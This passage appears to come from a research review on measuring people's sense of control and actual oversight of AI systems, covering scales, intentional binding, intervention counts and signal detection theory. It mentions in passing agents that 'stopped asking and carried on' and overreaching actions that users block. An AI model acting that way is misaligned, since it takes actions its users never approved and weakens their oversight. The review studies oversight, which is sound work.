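Observation can reveal a problem with control before anyone has built the system. *Increasing Perceived Agency in Human-AI Interactions* (Silva, 2019) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber tested an idea for a voice assistant that would let drivers accept trips without touching their phones. Silva, a researcher at the company, sat in the passenger seat and acted as the assistant, using a laptop connected to a small hidden speaker. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because participants believe they are using a working machine. Twelve drivers in New York and Chicago each spent an hour driving simulated trips without passengers.

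Silva wanted to know what drivers would ask for, how they would talk to the assistant and how many errors they would tolerate. The research goals did not include drivers' sense of agency, but drivers kept saying "yes" before the assistant had finished announcing a trip. Silva took these interruptions as a sign that they wanted to influence the conversation and not just wait for their turn.

A later trial supported Silva's interpretation, although interrupting might also be a sign of haste. Uber built a simple version that could not hear drivers while it was speaking and gave it to 38 drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area for two weeks. Some worried that they would miss a trip while they waited to answer, and those who reported this used the assistant less. The team then let drivers interrupt the assistant. Drivers in Australia who had the new version reported feeling more in control, but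 there was no comparison group to show how much of this was due to the change.

The trial also revealed a problem that the simulation had not. When a driver declined a trip, the assistant replied, "okay, we will let this one pass", which some drivers found sarcastic or authoritarian. Drivers were still free to decline, but the reply made the assistant sound like a superior. Uber changed it to "trip declined".

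### What these methods find and what they miss

All of these studies found things that a questionnaire would probably have missed, because its author has to think of the possible answers first. Salerno and colleagues, for example, planned a survey question about unexpected agent behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the ready-made answers were too restrictive. Few people would have thought to offer "it stopped asking and carried on" as an answer. Interviews also reveal workarounds, such as giving two agents the same prompt and trusting the result more if they agree. They can serve as a formative study too, as 12 did before a coding experiment.

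The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, warns that people may distort or forget incidents if they are interviewed long afterwards, and that they may not report routine ones. This is a serious weakness for research on approval prompts, because careless approvals that do no harm are routine.

Interviews don't reveal lapses that people never noticed. A developer who treats passing tests as proof that code is correct will know only about the faults that the tests caught. If the laboratory team had stopped at the passing score, they would have told an interviewer that their fly analysis was successful. Watching the developer helps only if the observer knows that the code is wrong, as when researchers have seeded an error in it.

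People also like to appear conscientious, so their admissions of carelessness are more believable than their claims of care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully. About a third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee described telling an agent to "just generate it" three hours before a deadline and reading none of the result.

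The samples are small, and most participants had similar backgrounds. Of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 15 were men, 15 worked in the United States and 12 worked for the researchers' own company. Developers at other companies were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. Apart from Uber's drivers, nearly everyone in these studies could program or was learning to, so the findings may not apply to people who can't, such as someone using an AI system to book a holiday.

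Samples like these cannot show how common anything is, and even a larger survey may not settle it. Almost half the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood their agents only partly or not at all, while 73.0% of the survey respondents claimed full understanding. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the frequency of answers between the interviews and the survey, because interviewees talked freely while respondents chose from a list. Both the interviews and the survey relied on volunteers.

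Many qualitative researchers would reply that they are not trying to measure frequency. McDonald and colleagues explain that a theme need not consist of the most common codes, only of those that matter to the research question. A single fly analysis is enough to prove that a correct number can hide an unacceptable method. Designers can also learn from one practitioner's account that "no" can have two meanings, and they can address the problem without knowing how many other people have had it.

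This reply is convincing for claims about what can happen and what people mean by it. It doesn't help a team that can afford to fix only one of two problems choose between them, and it cannot support the claim that developers rarely watch their agents, because that claim is about frequency.

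## Measuring the feeling of control

Interviews can show what a person means by feeling in control, but unlike rating scales, they don't produce a number that researchers can compare between two designs. Psychologists also infer the feeling indirectly, from how people judge very short intervals of time. Neither rating scales nor time judgments measure authority or effective control.

### Asking people to rate their control

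The simplest scale has one item. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on AI help with essay writing, participants rated their agreement with "I felt in control during the writing process" from 1 to 7. An item like this takes seconds to answer, but the researcher can't tell whether a participant who chose 3 was rating their control over the ideas, the wording or the pace.

Some teams write several items of their own and average them, which can mix control with other things in a single score. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes a content feed that an AI helps people explore. Its four items on perceived control include "I could change direction at any time", which is about authority, and "Content changes matched my expectations", which may be true even of a feed that nobody can steer. A person who felt unable to steer but liked the results could therefore get the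 same average as someone who steered freely and disliked them. The same questionnaire measures the sense of agency partly with "I understood why the system recommended this content", which is about understanding.

Participants may not distinguish agency from control as researchers do. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), people rated their agency and their control when using creative AI, and the two ratings correlated at 0.95. (At 1, either rating would perfectly predict the other.) Perhaps people treat the words as synonyms. They may also have rated a tool they liked highly on everything, since control correlated at about 0.85 with ratings of ownership and authorship too. Either way, a researcher learns little more by asking about both agency and control than by asking about control alone.

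Even crude ratings can detect a large difference. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared replying to an email without AI, by prompting an AI, and by answering an AI's questions. Participants rated their agency and control lowest when they answered the AI's questions. The reported statistics imply only 12 participants, but they ranked the three conditions in nearly the same order.

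### How researchers validate a scale

To validate a scale, researchers collect evidence that its items measure what they are supposed to. They begin by writing many more items than they need. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale for how well people feel they can predict a system. They asked 20 people what it means to understand an AI system, and another 20 what it means to feel able to predict one. Experts reviewed the items, and members of the public explained in interviews how they read them. From a pool of 60 items, the researchers kept six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

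The next step is usually factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations between the items. Suppose people who agree that they "felt in charge of the booking" also tend to agree that they "could change what the agent did", but their answers to "The agent was pleasant" follow a different pattern. The analysis would probably put the first two statements on one factor and the third on another. An item's loading shows how closely it is related to a factor, and researchers drop items with weak loadings. Ideally they then check the result on new people, because items chosen to fit one sample will fit it better than they fit others.

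Reliability is the consistency of the scores. Researchers can give people the same scale twice, as Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues (2026), in *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)*, did with 85 of their 316 participants after two weeks. More often they report Cronbach's alpha, which they can calculate from a single session. If a scale has k items with an average correlation of r between them, the standardised form of alpha is

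α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their agreement. Four items with an average correlation of 0.54 give an alpha of about 0.82, while six items with a lower average correlation, 0.48, give about 0.85. Alpha also doesn't show what the items have in common, so six versions of "I liked the agent" would have a high alpha without measuring the feeling of control.

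Researchers also check whether a scale's scores relate to other things as expected. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) showed people different versions of an AI travel agent responding to the same request for a budget trip to London. One version planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. If the scale works, this version should score lower for alignment with the user's values (a known-groups test). The researchers also expected alignment scores to rise with trust and fall with how creepy people found the system (convergent validity). They expected little relation to a person's general liking for technology, which is a separate trait (discriminant validity).

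Known-groups tests, which check whether a scale gives different scores to groups that should differ, are harder to design for felt control. People may feel equally in control of an agent they can stop and one they can't, so similar scores for the two could mean that the scale correctly measured a mistaken feeling. A better test would compare groups whose feelings should clearly differ, for example by telling only some participants that their stop button is disconnected.

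A single home-made item lacks most of this evidence. Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers cannot estimate how closely an item relates to the feeling behind it without other items to compare it with. The item may still be valid, but nobody has shown that it is. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of research on people's experience of ChatGPT, found validated instruments in only a quarter of the studies, while nearly a quarter of the measures had one item. The review also cites research in which single items were as reliable and valid as longer scales. That is plausible for a narrow question, such as whether a person felt able to cancel a particular booking, but less so for "control", which people can understand in several ways.

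### Whether a validated scale exists for AI

By late 2026 researchers had validated scales for particular kinds of felt control over AI, but no general scale had become standard. *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. It develops separate scales for perceived loss of autonomy and of personal control, and uses them in surveys about self-driving cars and automated shopping. Loss of control mattered more to people's acceptance of the cars, while loss of autonomy mattered more for shopping, where the choice itself is meaningful. The scales measure what people think an autonomous technology takes away from them, which is not quite the same as how much control they felt during a particular task.

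Other researchers have looked for a suitable scale and not found one. *Beyond Productivity* (2025), a review of tools that support creative work, reports that there was no validated measure of perceived agency for work with language models. In *AI Instructional Agent Improves Student's Perceived Learner Control and Learning Outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found no scale that suited both lectures by a human teacher and lectures by an AI that students could interrupt. They wrote their own, with items such as "In this class, I am able to control the way I learn." Its four items formed a single factor, with an alpha of 0.823. But Qin and colleagues chose those items using data from the same experiment, so new students might answer less consistently. Students with the AI lecturer reported more control than those with the human teacher, and they did have more, since they could pause the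 lecture.

Robotics research has the same gap. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glaw, 2026) reviews the research and recommends standard definitions and instruments.

Many teams borrow from the Sense of Agency Scale, which psychologists have validated in several languages. It measures people's general beliefs about their control over their own actions, with items such as "I am fully in control of what I do", as quoted in *Empowered or Constrained?*, a study of students' intentions to use AI. Someone may agree with this item and still feel that an agent ignored their instructions, so researchers rewrite the items for the system they are studying. For example, *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a 13-item version to measure how much control people felt they had over a wheelchair's movements. Rewriting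 the items is sensible, but the evidence that supports the original scale may not apply to the new wording.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, adapted the scale for household robots. They described four robots to 21 people, who answered six questions about each, including how much control and responsibility they would have. People gave the highest ratings to the robot they would steer by remote control. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted by itself after the user taught it, about 1.9 points lower for a fully autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer, and about 2.0 points lower for a robot steered by a paid stranger.

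The participants apparently cared more about whose wishes a robot followed than about whether it acted by itself. A traveller might likewise feel in control of an agent that works overnight under rules the traveller set. But the participants only watched a video and read descriptions, and none had lived with a robot that learned the wrong lesson from their teaching.

### Settings that do little or nothing

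In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built an experimental social media feed with settings for what it displayed. The settings worked for some people but changed the feed at random for others. People were more satisfied with a feed that had settings than with one that had none, whether or not the settings worked. Vaccaro and colleagues called the settings placebos.

Their interviews come closer to measuring felt control than satisfaction does. When the feed didn't show what people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. They could only have done so if they thought the settings gave them some influence. The deception worked partly because feeds are hard to check. A person who asks for more posts from close friends doesn't know which posts the system left out, whereas a traveller who sets a limit of 100 euros a night can see at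 once that a 140-euro room exceeds it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied people with a small amount of real authority over a model's forecasts. Participants forecast how well students had done in a standardised maths test, and earned more money for greater accuracy. They could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew to be imperfect. In the first experiment, about three quarters chose the model when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentile points, compared with only about a third when they could not change them.

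In another of the experiments, people who could move a model's forecast by only 2 points chose the model about as often as those who could move it by 10. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more. Being able to adjust the forecasts was useful mainly because it persuaded people to accept a model that forecast better than they did. With a worse model, it would have persuaded them to accept bad forecasts.

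Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a later study also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the comparison and mostly confirmed the finding about adjustments. They also let some people influence how the model was made. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing which information it used did not. Letting people influence both the making of the model and its forecasts worked no better than letting them influence only one.

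In experiments with 200 people, Schuff and colleagues also found that how predictable a system felt did not always match how well people could predict it. The system judged whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable people felt it was, but did not improve their predictions of what it would do. Making the system more random made their predictions less accurate, but they did not feel that it had become less predictable.

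*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that the choice was free. The paper separates agency over a decision, an action and an outcome, since a person can have one without the others. A spectator who picks a forced card does control the action of picking it up, but is wrong to feel that they controlled the decision. A traveller who approves the only hotel an AI agent displayed is in a similar position.

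### Inferring control from the sense of time

Ratings depend on what people believe and how they interpret the question, so psychologists have looked for a measure that people cannot easily adjust. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately press a button and cause a beep, they judge the press and the beep to be closer together in time than they were. The researchers called this effect intentional binding. When a participant's movement was involuntary, the movement and the beep seemed further apart than they were.

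*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) explains that binding interests researchers who study human-computer interaction because it is used as a sign of the feeling of agency, whereas rating scales capture the judgement of agency. Psychologists distinguish the feeling, an immediate background sense of "I did that", from the judgement, a considered answer to who caused something.

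The older way to measure binding is the Libet clock, named after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version. A hand goes round a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). The participant presses a button whenever they choose, and a beep follows 250 ms later. After the hand disappears, the participant reports where it was pointing at the press or, in other trials, at the beep.

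People misread a moving clock even when nothing is binding the events together, so the researcher also needs baselines. In some trials the participant presses the button and no beep follows. In others a beep comes without a press. An invented participant might produce these average errors:

| Event judged | On its own | When the press causes the beep | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10 ms too early | 12 ms too late | 22 ms later |
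| Beep | 15 ms too late | 23 ms too early | 38 ms earlier |

The press has moved 22 ms towards the beep (action binding) and the beep has moved 38 ms towards the press (outcome binding), which add up to a binding score of 60 ms. Both shifts are shorter than the roughly 43 ms the clock hand takes to cover a sixtieth of the face, so researchers average many repetitions to detect them. Bergström and colleagues used 30 repetitions for each type of judgement, and a session that compared three input devices took about 80 minutes.

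The quicker method is interval estimation, in which the participant guesses how long the gap between the action and the outcome was. If the gap lasted 500 ms and the guess is 450 ms, the error is −50 ms. A negative average error indicates binding, whereas on the Libet clock a positive score does. Participants don't have to watch a clock, so they can do a visual task at the same time. But researchers can't tell from the guesses whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome shifted, and Bergström and colleagues say that researchers generally consider the method less robust.

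### When the computer helps

*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought the method to research on computer interfaces. In the first experiment, 19 people caused a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it. Average binding was 43 ms for the button and 109 ms for the arm, so a gap of 250 ms felt like 207 ms with the button and 141 ms with the arm.

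The second experiment is more relevant to AI because the computer helped participants. They used a mouse to hit targets as quickly and accurately as they could, while the software pulled the pointer toward the targets at four levels of help, from none to very obvious. Each hit caused a beep after a random delay, and participants estimated the delay.

According to Coyle's (2013) summary in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, the computer could help up to a point without any detectable loss in the sense of agency. Beyond that point, binding weakened, even though the computer had correctly worked out what people wanted and was helping them do it. Coyle suggests there may be a "tipping point" that designers could aim for, but says the finding needs replication. An experiment with four levels of one kind of assistance can only locate such a point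 roughly, and the point may be different for other kinds.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a similar loss in a task closer to real work. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft at autopilot settings ranging from little to full automation. The more the autopilot did, the weaker the binding between participants' actions and their results. Participants' ratings of their own agency were related to the binding scores, so the direct and indirect measures supported each other in this experiment.

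### When the computer acts on an instruction

In both of these experiments people shared a task with a machine, whereas people who use an AI agent hand the task over. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a very simple case of handing over a task in two online experiments. They adapted an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person, the leader, pressed a button to signal another person, the follower, to press. The leader showed binding for the follower's press, but not for what that press caused.

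Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first experiment, which included 35 people in the analysis, had 120 rounds. In each round, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved that way. In half of the rounds participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their direction, while in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. After each round they estimated the length of one of the three gaps in the sequence.

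People underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, which indicates binding. They did not clearly underestimate or overestimate the gap between the beep and the voice. They overestimated the last gap, between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether they or the computer had chosen the direction.

Didion and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this task. The beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. Their second experiment removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which participants won or lost 10 points when a ghost moved left or right. Participants could choose the direction with an arrow key, and they chose the winning one 99% of the time. If they pressed the space bar instead, the computer again chose at random. After 18 rounds, participants also rated from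 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the ghost's movement.

This time, with 47 people in the analysis, binding appeared for the computer's immediate response. The average error for the gap between the key press and the voice was −42 ms. For the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement, it was +31 ms, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction again had no effect on binding, but it had a large effect on the ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, even if the ghost won points.

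Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not instinctively feel responsible for the results when a computer carries out their instructions, although they may accept responsibility when they think about it. The researchers therefore suggest that designers who want people to take responsibility should add friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and consider what they are asking for.

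The evidence for the ratings is stronger than the evidence that participants felt no link between their key press and the ghost's movement. Participants estimated the time between the computer's voice and the movement, neither of which was their own action. They never estimated the whole time from key press to movement, so a lack of binding between the voice and the movement doesn't directly show that they felt no such link.

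The calculation also complicates the comparison with zero. People tend to overestimate short gaps and underestimate long ones, so Didion and colleagues first subtracted the typical error for each gap length. They seem to have worked out the typical error from all the gaps together. If so, the corrected errors must average roughly zero overall, and a negative average for one gap more or less requires a positive one for another. The experiments still show that binding was stronger for the computer's first response than for the final outcome, and Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern in the uncorrected errors.

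The ratings also have more than one possible interpretation. Participants did make the ghost move when they pressed the space bar, since it would otherwise have stayed still, but they didn't control its direction. Most of them apparently took a question about causing the movement as a question about choosing it. That is a reasonable way to read the question, but it shows how much can depend on the wording of one item.

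### Intention or causation

Haggard and colleagues named the effect intentional binding, but it may only show that people think one event caused another. Toida summarises the case against the original interpretation. Buehner reported in 2012 that people also perceive a shorter gap between two events when a machine provides the causal link. Kirsch and colleagues in 2019 and Kong and colleagues in 2024 found that binding is not always stronger for a voluntary movement than for a passive one, in which something else moves the person's body. Bergström and colleagues report that other researchers found binding when people only watched someone else act.

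Supporters of the intentional interpretation can point to Haggard's original contrast, in which involuntary movements had the opposite effect. But people who move involuntarily may also feel that they did not cause the beep, so the contrast may have changed perceived causation as well as intention. Limerick and colleagues describe another result, in which people's judgement of when they had pressed shifted even in trials with no beep, provided a beep was likely to follow the press. Binding therefore depends partly on what people expect from their action, and not only on noticing afterwards that a beep followed. But people may expect their action to cause the beep, so this result does not settle whether binding reflects intention or perceived causation.

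If binding reflected intention, giving people a real choice might be expected to increase it, but the evidence is mixed. Toida cites a 2013 experiment in which people with more options showed more binding, and a 2019 experiment in which choice changed people's ratings of agency but not binding. Didion and colleagues' experiments agree with the 2019 result.

In reply, researchers have tried two ways of keeping what is useful in binding without tying it to intention. Limerick and colleagues favour the view that the sense of agency combines several cues, including signals from the body and information about the situation, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. On this view, intention is one influence among several. In Tanaka's more explicit 2024 model, a person estimates the probability that two events belong to the same causal sequence, given their earlier beliefs and the time between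 the events. The more probable this seems, the more the person's memory of the times shifts to fit that sequence. The model accounts for the estimates of many people, but not all.

Toida concludes that binding is real, but is not specific to intentional action and cannot serve as a direct reading of the sense of agency. This seems right, and it changes what the experiments on automation show. An autopilot that makes the decisions leaves the pilot with less causal influence as well as less to intend, so we would expect weaker binding whether it depends on causation or intention. However, a simple causal account does not easily explain the ghost game. The computer's voice seemed to make the ghost move, but people showed no binding between the two. Perhaps they thought of the voice as an announcement rather than a cause.

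### Whether binding matches what people report

Binding would still be useful to designers if it predicted what people say about a system. Bergström and colleagues tested this with three ways of giving a computer the same simple signal: pressing a button, tapping a touchpad and tapping one's own arm. In their first experiment, with 21 people in the analysis, average binding was 96 ms for the arm, 54 ms for the button and 41 ms for the touchpad. If ratings follow binding, people should report the most control with the arm.

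In the second experiment, 42 other people used each method for three minutes to shoot at flying saucers in a simple game. They then answered three questions about control, such as how far they agreed that "It felt like I was in control of the movements during the task". They rated the arm higher than the touchpad on all three questions, with effects of roughly the same size as the difference in binding. They did not rate the arm above the button on any question, and they rated the button higher on the one about the degree of control they had felt.

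The likely explanation is that the button worked better. People hit about 96% of the targets with it, compared with 92% for both the arm and the touchpad, and the screen displayed their hit rate. Those who hit more targets also tended to report more control, although the correlation was only 0.22. Bergström and colleagues conclude that binding and ratings may be related when performance is equal, and that differences in performance can hide the relationship. They don't recommend using either one alone to measure an interface's quality.

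The two experiments had different participants, so they could not show whether the people with the strongest binding also reported the most control. An earlier study by Dewey and Knoblich measured both in the same people and found no correlation.

Binding is also a poor fit for most AI agents. Limerick and colleagues note that it works best for a single action whose result follows in less than a second, but an agent may take minutes or hours to book a trip. Ratings can cover the whole task, but success may raise them, as it seems to have done in the shooting game. If the Lisbon hotel is lovely, the traveller may remember being in control of a booking they approved without reading.

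## Measuring whether people intervene and catch errors

Researchers count participants' actions to learn what they did, not just how they felt about it. To tell whether those actions helped, researchers also need to know which of the system's outputs were wrong.

### Counting edits, refusals and time

Researchers usually measure how much control people exercise by counting edits, refusals, takeovers, and switches between automatic and manual work, and by recording time spent checking. Driving researchers also record steering, and some researchers who study agents count the overreaching actions that people block. A count means little without the number of opportunities to intervene, since five refusals are a lot in ten prompts but very few in five hundred.

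Edits are easy to count, but an edit can make a good output worse. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to judge what they took to be an AI's answers to questions about short videos. Half of them also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in each video. All 28 used the diagram, and 16 changed or deleted part of it. But only 15 of the 28 had AI-generated diagrams. The other 13 were unknowingly looking at correct reference data, so at least one of the 16 must have edited a diagram that was already correct.

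The time people spend checking is an ambiguous measure, because a long pause may mean careful reading, confusion or an interruption. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who received an AI's recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who received only tools for exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

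### Predicting when people switch control

In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied how eight members of a chess club shared control with an AI in hand-and-brain chess. In this game, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", decides which piece of that type to move and where. At every turn the player chose one role and the AI took the other. The AI was Maia, a chess program that imitates human play, including mistakes, so players could not simply trust it. Excluding turns on which the choice hardly mattered, the players made 381 choices and switched roles in 133 of them.

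A webcam tracked the players' eyes. Before a switch, their gaze ranged more widely over the board, and the positions were slightly more critical. The moves after a switch were worse by about a tenth of a pawn on a chess engine's scale, but players tended to switch in harder positions, so this doesn't show that switching harmed their play. The statistical tests also treat the turns as independent, although they came from only eight people, so the differences look more certain than they are.

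Nargund and colleagues then trained a model to predict, second by second, whether a player was about to switch. They scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted switches that happened) and recall R (the share of actual switches that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The model had an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, when it used behavioural signs such as gaze and facial expression. Adding facts about the chess position raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 64.7% but lowered its F1 score to 0.63.

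These results are modest. Players switched on about 35% of turns, so a rule that always predicted "no switch" would have been right about 65% of the time, and one that always predicted a switch would have had an F1 of about 0.52. This comparison is rough because the researchers tested the model on one-second samples, not whole turns. The training and test data came from the same games, so the results don't show how well the model would predict a new player's switches.

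In interviews after the games, players gave reasons for their choices that eye-tracking could not reveal. They often let the AI choose the piece when they had many options or did not know what to do, and chose it themselves when a valuable piece was in danger. Some took more control after the AI had played badly. Others followed a fixed rule, such as letting the AI choose unless they already had a move in mind. Before playing, all eight players had said which role they would prefer, but only three acted on that preference, so asking people in advance would have been a poor substitute for observing them.

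### Recording a whole episode of delegation

A count of switches leaves out what people handed over and what they checked afterwards. In October 2026 Chiatti and colleagues proposed recording the whole sequence, which they call an enacted delegation trace. It has three parts:

- scope, meaning how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is
- oversight, which here means only the checking that follows
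- recovery, meaning whether the person notices a problem and takes back control

For the trip to Lisbon, a trace might record that the traveller handed over the hotel search and the payment, opened the refund terms for two of three hotels, then noticed that the booking was for the wrong week and cancelled it. Chiatti and colleagues want researchers to interpret the three parts together, since someone who hands over a lot but quickly recovers from a mistake may be overseeing the agent better than someone who hands over little and checks nothing. They would also record time pressure, what is at stake and how competent the person thinks the AI is, because people may skip a check when they trust the system or are in a hurry.

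Their study of video questions shows why they wanted a better measure than a trust rating. After each answer, people rated their trust and said whether they would refuse the AI's help with a similar video, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing to delegate more were about 15 times higher. Yet in 172 of the 217 cases with high trust, people wanted to check or refuse. These were intentions about a hypothetical task, and "check" could mean anything from glancing at the result to working out the answer again.

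Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system for recording traces. A trace would be much more informative than a count of edits, but it can show recovery only when something goes wrong, and ordinary logs don't show which outputs were faulty. The researchers therefore plan to include seeded errors.

### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

Some systems only advise, so there is nothing to stop or take over. Researchers can then ask for a judgement before and after the advice and calculate the weight of advice:

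weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant's fit for a job at 40 out of 100, an AI recommends 70, and the recruiter settles on 55. The recruiter moved halfway towards the AI's rating, so the weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the recruiter ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the recruiter's first rating is close to the AI's. A recruiter who began at 69 and ended at 72 would have a weight of 3, and the weight for one who began at 70 would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

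*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* reports an experiment in which 181 people judged fictional job applications with recommendations from an AI. In three groups, either the participants or a third party had some control over the AI, and the fourth was a comparison group. The weight of advice differed between the four groups (p = 0.041). It was 0.27 higher when a third party verified the system than in the comparison group (p = 0.011), and the other two groups' averages were also higher than the comparison group's. The reported test statistic implies 187 participants, not 181, which is a reason for some caution about p-values this close to the significance threshold.

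Third-party verification gives the recruiter no extra power over the system. The result therefore suggests that reassurance makes people rely on an AI more, but it provides little evidence about whether they control it better. Relying on the AI more is an improvement only if its advice is good.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with this problem by looking at cases where a person and an AI initially disagree, and comparing how often people accept the AI's advice when it is correct and when it is incorrect. Someone who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often is following the AI without distinguishing between them.

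### Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

This comparison comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study oversight, with errors in the AI's output as the signal. An overseer's decision then has four possible outcomes:

| | Output is faulty | Output is sound |
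|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides it | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer lets it stand | Miss | Correct rejection |

In the usual version of the theory, the overseer forms an impression of how wrong each output is. Faulty outputs seem more wrong on average, but some correct outputs seem more wrong than some faulty ones. The overseer overrides any output that seems more wrong than a cutoff. A lower cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms.

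Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average faulty output and the average sound one, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of faulty outputs overridden) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs overridden):

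d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that proportion of the distribution below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the overseer overrides readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to override.

In an invented example, three overseers each review the same 100 outputs, 10 of which are faulty.

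| Overseer | Faulty outputs overridden (of 10) | Sound outputs overridden (of 90) | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 | 40% | 1.21 | −0.24 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10% | 1.95 | 0.72 |
| C | 4 | 36 | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |

A's hit rate is 0.80 and false-alarm rate is 32/90, or 0.356. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.356) is −0.37, d′ is 0.84 + 0.37 = 1.21. C overrides 40% of both the faulty and the sound outputs, so C does no better than chance at telling them apart.

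B is the best of the three at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but a researcher who counted interventions would conclude that B exercises the least control and that A and C exercise equal control. Counting only caught errors would put A first and leave out A's 32 needless overrides. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since someone who never overrode anything would be right on 90 outputs without catching any errors, while A is right on only 66 (8 hits and 58 correct rejections).

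### How costs decide between overseers

B's higher sensitivity does not automatically make B the better choice. Suppose the outputs are hotel bookings and each needless override wastes 10 euros' worth of someone's time. The total cost then depends on how much a missed fault costs. (This assumes that overriding a faulty booking puts it right, although people can notice an error and still fail to correct it.)

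| Overseer | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs €50 | Total if a miss costs €200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | €420 | €720 |
| B | 4 | 4 | €240 | €840 |
| C | 6 | 36 | €660 | €1,560 |

A has two fewer misses than B but 28 more false alarms, so A is preferable only if a miss is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. C is worse than both because it has more misses and more false alarms.

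But the employer could ask B to be more suspicious. If B then caught eight faults, the theory predicts about 12 false alarms, compared with A's 32. At 200 euros per miss, B's total would fall to about 520 euros, below A's 720. An employer who valued A's hit rate might therefore do better to keep B, provided B can change the cutoff on request.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best cutoff. Leaving out any rewards for correct decisions, it is:

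β* = (number of sound outputs / number of faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The overseer should override an output if the evidence against it is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. In the example, β* is 9 × 10/50 = 1.8 when a miss costs 50 euros and 9 × 10/200 = 0.45 when it costs 200, so the same person should demand much stronger evidence before overriding when a miss costs 50 euros. On this view, an overseer relies too much on the AI if their cutoff is so high that they accept too many faulty outputs for the stakes, and is too suspicious if it is so low that they override too many sound ones.

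Neither measure includes the effort of checking outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach the 76% reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Problems with counting hits and false alarms

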